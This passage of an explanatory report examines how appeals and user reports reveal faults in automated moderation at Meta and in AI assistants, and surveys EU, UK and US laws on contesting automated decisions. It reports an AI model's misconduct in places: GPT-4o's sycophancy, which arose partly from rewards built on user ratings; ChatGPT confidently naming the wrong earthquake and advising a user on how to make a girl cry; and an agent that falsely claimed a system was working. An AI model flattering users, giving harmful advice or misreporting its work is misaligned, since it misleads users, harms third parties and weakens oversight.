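Instagram demoted (showed to fewer people) slightly more posts for nudity than it removed, and software made all the demotions. People appealed about one removal in five but only one demotion in 3,800. They may not notice demotions, or may not mind them much. When they did appeal a demotion, they won more than half the time, not far below the success rate for removals. An overseer who relied on the number of appeals would think the demotion system was almost flawless, and no other figure here shows whether it is.

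After appeals, Instagram restored about 25,000 EU accounts per day. Software had made 92% of the original decisions to close accounts. Meta notes that some errors go uncorrected and that a restoration doesn't always mean the original decision was wrong. For example, some of the restored accounts may have looked fake until their owners proved who they were.

Meta reports a more flattering figure in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026): it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. At that scale, a rate below 0.1% could still mean 100 million wrongful removals. The figure also doesn't show how often a removal is wrong, because it is a share of everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing.

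Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated removals that it later reverses. For Instagram posts, the rate ranged from 6.1% in Spanish to 22.1% in Danish, with Dutch at 21.3%. This is much closer to an oversight signal, because it suggests roughly where to look. Perhaps the software is less accurate in Danish and Dutch, or perhaps people who write in those languages are more likely to appeal. Checking a random sample of Danish removals would show which explanation is right.

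Meta says it monitors how many people appeal against each tool's decisions and how often they win. If the figures look abnormal, its engineers may have people check a sample of the tool's recent decisions, or withdraw the tool. Meta also regularly audits random samples. This procedure is close to the two-step search that works best in theory, but Meta's description of it includes no example of a model that was retrained or withdrawn because of appeals.

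Outsiders would struggle to trace a fault to a model on their own. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the eight largest platforms' periodic reports with the individual decisions those platforms file in an EU database, and found problems at all eight. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled none of their filed decisions as fully automated. Researchers therefore could not use those labels to compare mistakes made by software with those made by people.

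### The account bans of 2025

In 2025 many people complained that Meta had banned them by mistake, often for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 signed a petition, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta admitted that a "technical error" had suspended some Facebook Groups and said it was fixing the problem. But it said it had seen no evidence of a significant increase in mistakes more widely, according to the BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem*.

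Both sides could be right. Instagram was restoring millions of accounts in the EU alone, so tens of thousands of users could have been wrongly banned and angry without any increase in the error rate. But a steady error rate is a weak defence if the rate was already high.

The BBC followed a former teacher from London it called Ryan. Instagram banned him in May under its child exploitation policy. He appealed for a month, and the BBC understands that a human moderator checked his case in June and confirmed the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Instagram banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

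Ryan's case suggests that human review doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If Meta was right to apologize, its moderator had looked at the case and repeated the mistake. The second ban also suggests that Meta had corrected his account without fixing the cause of the error. Deleted debts can return to credit reports for a similar reason.

A luckier user, a 21-year-old in Texas, got her account back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Meta frequently reversed bans when journalists asked about them, so it evidently could correct these cases once someone looked at them properly.

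It is hard to tell whether a person or an AI decides an ordinary appeal. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026), which retells a New York Times investigation, reports that Meta is giving AI more power to handle appeals as well as bans. In one case it describes, Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers, lost her appeal after a week and was told by Meta that she could not request another review.

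Meta's figures suggest that software decides many appeals, but they don't prove it. The median time to decide an appeal across Facebook and Instagram was 0.9 hours. If people had spent five minutes on each of Instagram's 11.9 million account appeals in the EU alone, the work would have taken roughly a thousand full-time staff over those six months. A company of Meta's size could afford that. But software may instead decide most appeals early on and leave people only those that go further, which would also fit Meta's statement.

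Meta told the New York Times that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff, and that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Meta (2026) plans to rely less on outside moderation contractors as it introduces the new systems. Even if the AI is more accurate, it could still be bad at reviewing appeals against its own decisions. The Texan user wondered whether Instagram had mistaken a photo of her and an adult friend in bikini tops for a picture of children. If so, the same model would probably make the same mistake when given the same photo. A different model, or a person who also saw proof of the women's ages, would have a better chance of catching it.

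In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked platforms to let users explain their appeals in writing, prioritise human review in borderline cases and tell users what part automation played. Many of the more than 750 people who had sent in comments thought software had decided both their ban and their appeal.

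### What outside reviewers see

Users in the EU can also take a case to an out-of-court dispute body independent of the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes one that is free for users and covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. The platforms have to engage with it in good faith, but its decisions don't bind them.

From April 2025 to March 2026 the centre made 10,285 decisions, 88% of them in the user's favour. Most of these were default decisions, which the centre makes when a platform doesn't send it the content it needs to review. The centre reviewed the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

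Default decisions affect other bodies' figures too. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a body based in Berlin, found 84.4% of platform decisions unjustified. Eder, Russo and their colleagues all work for either User Rights or Tremau, a company that sells moderation tools. In cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it had to decide 66% with information missing, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favour. The 84.4% figure therefore partly reflects how often platforms failed to cooperate.

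The evidence gap is largest for account bans. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but got the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those. Meta supplied content for fewer than 100 of over 4,600 disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. The centre says platforms sometimes told it they couldn't find the content. So outsiders have checked almost none of the decisions behind the 2025 complaints, and they can't know whether the few they saw were typical.

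The centre's best evidence of system failures comes from organisations that file disputes in bulk. digiQ, a Slovak digital safety group, disputed posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, migrants and other minorities. These posts had either got past the platforms' automated filters or never been assessed. The centre reviewed many of them and disagreed with the platform in 84% of cases. A Polish anti-racism group won 64% of its cases, and a Belgian group that reported ethnic hatred among people from the Balkans won 67%.

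These groups choose which posts to dispute, so 84% is not an error rate for moderation in Slovak, but it is a good reason for platforms and regulators to test how well the filters work in that language. The figure also includes errors that the author of a hateful post has no reason to report. The centre passed the groups' findings to the European Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks.

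The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the three groups' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. User Rights found that TikTok's handling of a case ended up in line with User Rights' decision nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. A platform that won't carry out a decision to remove one post seems unlikely to retrain a model because of it.

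### From one ruling to a changed system

Robodebt allows a fairly direct comparison between appeals that change one case and appeals that change a system. The tribunal and the Federal Court both rejected income averaging. The department could treat a tribunal ruling as the end of one person's debt, and because the ruling was not public, nobody outside asked about the other debts. It couldn't treat a public Federal Court judgment that way. More appeals to the tribunal would probably have made little difference, because the government already had the information it needed in 2017. A duty to either change the policy or challenge the ruling in public could have ended the scheme two years earlier.

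The Oversight Board shows how a private company can build in a duty of that kind. The Board decides very few cases, but it also makes recommendations about Meta's general rules, and Meta responds publicly to each one. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations and committed to carrying out, or at least exploring, 80% of them. For example, it now gives more specific notices to everyone whose posts it removes because of a government report. However, the Board cannot hear users' appeals against account bans. Meta itself referred the Board's first case about a ban, and the Board agreed with Meta's decision. Because the Board had not examined a wrongful ban, its recommendations on them had to draw on public comments and earlier complaints.

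Recommendations and rulings work best on faults that someone can describe. The Australian tribunal could identify averaging as the mistake, and the US Department of Labor could tell Michigan to stop averaging. Nobody who reviews Ryan's account can identify the fault in the model that may have banned him, because the file shows that the decision was wrong but not what in the model caused it. To find out who else the model has wrongly banned, Meta's engineers would have to sample similar bans, including some that nobody appealed, and check each one.

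## What user reports have shown about AI assistants

Someone who gets a bad answer from an AI assistant can press a thumbs-down button, write to the developer or post about it online. The first two resemble a dispute but rarely lead to a decision about the answer. Developers still read these reports. Accounts published by OpenAI and Anthropic of several faults in ChatGPT and Claude give some idea of how much users helped to find each one.

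### Why a bad answer is hard to dispute

Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a job has no record to compare the answer with, unlike Rebecca Sheppard, who had a letter showing that a student loan wasn't hers. Even a factual answer can be hard to challenge, because people tend to ask about things they don't know. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), an OpenAI study of real conversations, describes a user who felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where the epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently named the wrong earthquake, then insisted there was no evidence of a recent one in the area, which the user could dispute only because they had felt it.

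Users may also like an answer that harms them. A borrower wants a false debt removed, but someone who is told that their reckless plan is brilliant may be pleased with the answer. In other cases the harm falls on someone outside the conversation. Sheahan describes ChatGPT repeatedly advising a user on how to make a girl cry, and because the girl never saw the advice, she was in no position to report it.

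When a credit bureau deletes a loan from one person's report, nobody else's report changes. Retraining or withdrawing an AI model affects every user, so one repair can correct the cause of an error for all of them, but it can also introduce a new fault for all of them.

### The flattery that users rated highly

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly with users' ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that during one stage of training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement).

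Ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the flattery worse. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which can sometimes add to the flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

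Users' reactions then helped the update pass its review. OpenAI gave the updated model to a small group of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, it saw from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of users' reports from that of its own monitoring, but Dai and colleagues consider the public reports essential.

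Users both caused the fault and exposed it, through two kinds of feedback that measured different things. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer. Someone who stopped taking their medication because ChatGPT praised the decision might well have pressed it. The people who posted examples were often deliberately testing whether the model would still agree with absurd or dangerous prompts, and their readers could judge the answers without being flattered themselves.

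Using ratings as a reward also skips the investigation that a dispute is supposed to receive. Training moves the model towards whatever people like, and nobody checks whether they were right to like it. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when users' ratings look good.

Other reports from the same period had less effect. Reddit threads described people developing "spiritual delusions" over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, in many cases before the April update. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI took less decisive action partly because the problem was more complex, with no single update to withdraw. They also think individual stories on Reddit were weaker evidence of a systematic fault than thousands of similar posts on Twitter.

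### Contradictory reports about Claude

In August 2025 some users began saying that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces their reports to three faults in the software and servers that run the model.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers accidentally made this misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for a particular chip, and it sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

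The reports were hard to interpret for several reasons:

- While the first fault was rare, the reports looked like the ordinary variation in what users say.
- A user whose request went to the wrong server would probably be sent there again for follow-up questions. One person could therefore have a terrible afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing.
- The three faults had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, so the reports together did not point to one cause.
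- Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not submitted as feedback.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company opened an investigation in late August because user reports were increasing, but it had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. Reports jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, and engineers did not immediately see the link. Anthropic deployed a fix for the first fault on September 4, a month after the fault began.

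User reports were more useful for locating faults when they were specific. Anthropic credits descriptions of particular changes, examples of odd behaviour and patterns across different uses. After finding the compiler bug in one model, it noticed reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, and reversed the change there too.

This bug also shows how a repair can introduce a fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a related problem. In August, its engineers rewrote the code to fix what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler bug.

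OpenAI had a similar experience with Codex, its programming assistant. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began because users increasingly said Codex had gotten worse, although the company's main measurements showed no decline. The team rebuilt its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, and was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day. It found several small faults rather than a single large one, including older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

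The investigation may have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing it to a change that OpenAI had released on October 1, 2025, before the investigation. The user reported the fault in January 2026 with a cause, steps to reproduce it and measurements, and says it was fixed the next day. This is one person's account, and it doesn't establish how many of the earlier reports the fault would explain.

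### Fixes that help some users and hurt others

A second decline in Claude's performance began on March 4, 2026, when Anthropic reduced the default amount of thinking in Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic made the change because some users had said that Claude Code thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Others then said that it felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains.

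The first group's reports were accurate but one-sided. People who got good answers from the longer thinking had no reason to write in until they lost it. An overseer who counts reports about the current version of a model will hear mostly about its drawbacks, and may remove something that many people value but haven't mentioned.

Two other changes made Claude Code worse that spring. On March 26, Anthropic tried to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so that they would resume faster. A bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. On April 16, Anthropic told the model to keep its answers short. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader test later showed a 3% drop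 in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic says it eventually found and fixed these problems thanks to people who used the feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples. As in 2025, though, it struggled at first to tell the reports apart from normal variation, and its tests did not reproduce the faults.

The longest documented path from user reports to a cause in training concerns ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users said it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the company to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time.

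The habit of mentioning goblins became more obvious in GPT-5.4. OpenAI then compared the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI checked the reward it had used to train this personality and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit had then spread to answers that did not use the personality.

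The problem continued for a time after OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but the next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training. When employees saw that GPT-5.5 had the same habit, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it in Codex. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but fixing a serious fault could take just as long. The habit also spread from one personality to the whole model, which suggests a risk in using retraining as a repair: a reward that corrects one behaviour may change others.

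### What researchers found in user reports

Outside researchers cannot inspect a model's training, but they can collect reports and look for patterns. Dai and colleagues studied AI scribes at a US hospital system and found that medication errors were the largest topic in doctors' comments. They also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors. Some doctors said the scribes were accurate and their notes needed little editing, while others described invented diagnoses, symptoms and examination findings. The researchers treat the comments as evidence that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. They do not say whether the scribes' makers already knew about the problems.

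In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Canvas Medical, studied 107 pieces of feedback about the company's tool Hyperscribe. One clinician reported that the tool had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. The team traced such mistakes to vague instructions about who was speaking. After the team rewrote the instructions and switched to better speech recognition software, reports of these mistakes fell.

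Over three months, the share of feedback that reported errors fell from 79% to 30%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because clinicians might have grown tired of reporting a problem and stopped. The company also tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases. The median score stayed at about 84% through several changes to instructions and structure, then rose to about 95% when the company adopted newer underlying models. Feedback probably helped fix particular faults, but the largest measured improvement came from the newer models.

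*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* comes closest to testing whether user reports could have given an early warning. The researchers collected 137,154 posts from 89,346 people between December 2022 and November 2025. Software grouped the posts by topic, and a language model labelled them. The researchers replayed the posts in order through a monitor that used sequential tests, like those in the study of vaccine reports. The monitor detected the growth in emotional engagement with ChatGPT by October 2024, about six months before the flattery episode brought GPT-4o's behaviour to wide public attention and before any public acknowledgment by OpenAI.

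This test was retrospective, so nobody received a warning in 2024. OpenAI may also have known more than it said. In its account of the flattery episode, the company mentions existing research on emotional reliance that was not yet part of its launch checks. But it also admits that a year earlier it had not seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice, which suggests that an alert could have been useful.

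The posts might have reflected a change in who used the forum, but separate evidence suggests that behaviour changed too. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined participants' actual conversations and found that the share who used ChatGPT as a companion rose from around 40% after May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025.

Many of the posts that revealed this trend were not objections. About 20% of the posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, excluding those that also discussed companionship, were personal stories about its positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. A channel that accepted only error reports would have missed these people, even though a developer concerned about dependence would want to know about them.

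User reports can favour a model that its developer is worried about. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* found that at least 30% of the posts objecting to GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o in August 2025 involved emotional engagement, though companionship and emotional issues accounted for only about 2% of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI briefly brought the older models back after the backlash, then retired them in February 2026. The number of posts reflected how much some users cared, but not whether the attachment was good for them.

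In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. They found about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI. The model sorted these into 12 categories and 47 narrower topics, such as grief over a discontinued AI companion and agents that take actions nobody asked for. Nearly half of the posts involved general frustration with a product.

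To check the search, two researchers read 50 posts the model had accepted and 50 it had rejected. The reported results imply that 15 of the accepted posts did not describe an AI harm and that one of the rejected posts did. The model rejected about 5 million posts, so if one in 50 of those described a harm, the search missed roughly 100,000 such posts. A sample of 50 is too small to make this estimate reliable, but the search probably missed a larger share of harms than this evenly split sample suggests.

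Rowe and colleagues say that their method reduces the time needed to detect harm from months to days, but they did not test whether it would have found any harm before the developer or the press did. Posts about grief did increase within days of OpenAI replacing or retiring GPT-4o, but OpenAI knew when it was making those changes. The results are better evidence that the method can track people's reactions quickly and find topics that expert lists leave out.

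### Appeals against account bans

People who lose access to an assistant have a more formal way to object. Anthropic bans accounts for reasons such as repeatedly violating its usage policy or registering from an unsupported location. A banned user can log in to appeal, and Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* promises a reply "as soon as we can". OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* tells users to appeal by email or through its support service. OpenAI says it "may reassess" the decision and will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds.

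Few appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeed. From July to December 2024 the company banned 1.1 million accounts, received about 36,000 appeals and reversed about 1,500 bans, a success rate of roughly 4% (Anthropic, *Platform Security*, 2025). In the first half of 2025 it banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). In the second half it banned 1.45 million accounts. According to the campaign site No AI Lockout, which cites Anthropic's figures, the company received 52,000 appeals in that period and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3%.

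Instagram's users in the EU appealed 27% of account closures in early 2025 and won 39% of those appeals. Anthropic's much lower figures could mean that its bans are more accurate, that its reviewers are stricter, or that many of its bans affect people who run large numbers of accounts and open another instead of appealing. The totals don't show which of these explanations apply.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). To find out whether a new detection rule was wrongly banning some group, an overseer would need the appeals sorted by the reason for the ban and the rule that triggered it. Even then, the appeals would test the system for banning accounts and reveal little about the assistant's answers.

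### Alternatives to a feedback button

A feedback button sends a private message to the developer, who can investigate it, ignore it or use it for training. People outside the company generally can't count the messages or find out what happened to them. Researchers have proposed channels that would make reports more useful and harder to ignore.

One is third-party flaw disclosure, in which an outsider documents a fault and reports it through an agreed process. Dai and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others that includes a worksheet for such reports. The Codex user's report is a good informal example. It included the fault's cause and a way to reproduce it, so OpenAI had much less to investigate. It was also public, so others could see whether the company responded. But few users can do this work. Disclosure also works better for a bug that anyone can reproduce than for a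 harm that develops over weeks of private conversation.

Adverse event reporting collects reports of harm, even when no one knows the cause. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, proposes collecting structured reports of failures, misuse and unexpected behaviour from developers and from the people and organisations that use their models. Private companies currently hold most information about how AI systems perform after release. The proposed system would let the government learn from this information and decide where new rules are needed. Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue that a government could start small and expand the system over time, without necessarily creating a new agency.

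Developers' participation matters because they can report faults that users never saw. But collecting reports doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problems they describe, and a duty to answer each one might produce only form letters, as it did at the credit bureaus. Dai and colleagues' proposal would therefore require a response to patterns in the reports. In their ChatGPT example, reports of widespread, dangerous sycophancy would lead OpenAI to restore the previous model and examine why its tests had missed the problem.

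An outside organisation can't restore an earlier version of a model, so it has to persuade someone else to act. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm. FairFare, which combined drivers' pay records from ride-hailing apps, had more success, and its statistics led directly to legislation.

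### Failures that users rarely notice

Even with better reporting channels, users can't report faults they don't notice. In June 2026, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Without such a notice, a user who receives a weaker answer may assume that the model couldn't do better.

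AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, can hide their failures in a similar way. Rowe and colleagues quote a user whose agent repeatedly claimed a system was connected and working. The user tested the system and found the agent had never set up an essential part. Someone who trusted the agent would have had nothing to report until the system failed.

Sheahan's study looked for failures without relying on user reports. OpenAI used AI models to search conversations for signs that a user was becoming upset or discouraged, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. In such conversations, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the company's published rules for its models. Users appeared unable to notice some of the failures. But the method searches for worsening moods, so it would probably miss flattery that made people feel better. It also covers only users whose settings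 let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

Small biases are even harder for users to notice. Suppose an assistant should recommend two equally good products equally often, but recommends one of them 52% of the time. Each answer is reasonable, so no user has an error to report. A researcher would need about 5,000 conversations to have a good chance of detecting the bias. Over ten million conversations, the assistant would recommend that product 200,000 more times than it should.

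OpenAI's goblins were a small bias of this kind, and people noticed them because the word is so strange. A model that gave slightly lower scores to job applications with certain names would leave no such clue, and the applicants might never see their scores. To find that bias, an auditor would have to give the model thousands of applications that differ only in the name and compare the scores.

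## What the law requires of contest channels for AI, and what the evidence says to add

A person who gets a bad answer from an AI assistant usually has no legal right to a ruling on it. People have more rights when an automated system refuses them a loan or a job, or removes their post. By December 2026, the EU and the UK had given people rights to challenge many such decisions, and Colorado and California were weeks away from doing so. Most of these laws help the individual who objects but don't require anyone to learn from the objections.

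### Rights to contest in Europe

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids organisations to make fully automated decisions about a person that have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by another law or based on the person's explicit consent. Organisations that rely on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

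A lender could try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever a credit score suggests. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 22 doesn't require organisations to count the decisions people contest or to repair the system behind them. The closest text is a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, which calls on organisations to correct the causes of inaccurate data and minimise errors.

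The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify digital regulation. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, then produced a draft that appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The original Article 22 still applied in June 2026, when this part of the package was on its way to the European Parliament (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026).

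The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened Article 22 in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have generally been allowed to make fully automated decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about a significant decision and let them comment on it, get human intervention and contest it. Since June 2026, they have also had to have a procedure for complaints about how they handle personal data. Ministers may require them to report how many complaints they receive, but readers could learn little from that number without also knowing the outcomes and the number of decisions.

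The EU's AI Act adds two rights. One, in Article 86, lets people seriously affected by a decision demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, hiring and public benefits. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

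Under Article 85, anyone who has grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The European Commission's *Recital 170* page confirms that companies and organisations can complain too, so a charity could collect cases and file them together. The authority must take complaints "into account" when it decides what to investigate, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. This makes Article 85 one of the few provisions under which individual reports inform an overseer. But a wrong decision is not necessarily a breach, because a lender might follow every rule in the Act and still refuse a loan to someone who qualifies.

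*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, another part of the simplification package, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Articles 85 and 86 unchanged but delayed the main rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027. Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply yet. A lender could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until those rules apply.

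If a high-risk system is in use before December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that introduced a scoring model in 2026 and never redesigned it might therefore never have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation. The GDPR separately entitles people to information about the logic of fully automated decisions.

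Complaining under Article 85 may also be difficult in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires the most. Article 20 gives users at least six months to dispute, for free, a decision to remove their post or close their account. People who reported a post can also dispute a decision to leave it up. The platform must not decide these disputes by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users go on to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Other articles require platforms to publish how many disputes they received, how many decisions they reversed and how accurate their automated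 tools are. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those their moderation systems create.

A platform can report accuracy in a way that depends on who appeals. Meta's "automation overturn rate" counts a decision as a mistake only if Meta later reversed it, so mistakes that nobody disputed or noticed count as correct.

### Rights to contest in the United States

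Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the 2024 version's requirements that companies review high-risk systems for discrimination every year and report any discrimination they find to the state's attorney general.

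Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a company that uses an automated system to help refuse someone a job, home or loan has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask the company to correct factual errors in their data, but has no right to correct a prediction or score. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not simply defer to the system.

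People can also ask for the system's name and version number, where the company has them. If 40 applicants refused by different landlords compared their letters, they might discover that the same version of the same screening tool had assessed them all.

The law has large gaps. It exempts many healthcare organisations, treats insurers that follow a separate state law as compliant and does not cover content moderation. It also excludes some fraud prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like Michigan's. General-purpose chatbots are excluded too if they aren't intended for such decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, criticises the exemptions and the fact that individuals can't sue.

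California's new privacy regulations also begin to apply to existing automated decision systems on January 1, 2027. They let people opt out of automated decisions about, for example, lending and employment. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a business need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. An overseer learns more from appeals than from opt-outs, because someone who opts out avoids the system's mistakes, but nobody learns what the system would have decided.

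The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends more than these state laws require. Measure 3.3 of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, calls for organisations to let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes, and to include these reports and appeals in the metrics they use to evaluate the system.

| | Who may contest? | Must a person review? | Must anyone count the results? | Must anyone publish them? | Must anyone fix the cause? |
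|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People facing a serious, fully automated decision | Yes, on request, in most cases | No | No | No, only a non-binding recital |
| UK law of 2025 | Much the same | Yes, on request | Not yet | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone who suspects a breach | No | No | No | Only if an authority finds a breach |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People facing a serious high-risk decision, who get an explanation only | No | No | No | No |
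| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Platform users and people who report posts | Yes, at least in part | Yes, under other articles | Yes, under other articles | Partly, on the largest platforms |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | People refused something or offered worse terms | Yes, if commercially reasonable | No | No | No |
| California, for existing systems from January 2027 | People facing a significant decision | Only if the appeal replaces the opt-out | Not for appeals | No | No |
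| NIST, Measure 3.3 (voluntary) | Users and affected communities | Not specified | Recommended | No | Not in this measure |

### What the laws leave out

Explanations help people notice an error, and rights to contest let them dispute it. Several laws then require a human to review the decision, and Colorado's is unusual in specifying what evidence the reviewer must consider. Most of these laws don't require anyone to combine the results of separate disputes, or to look for the cause of an error and fix it.

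The AI Act will fill part of this gap. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems must monitor how those systems perform in use and correct any that don't meet the Act's requirements. But a system can meet those requirements and still make many mistakes.

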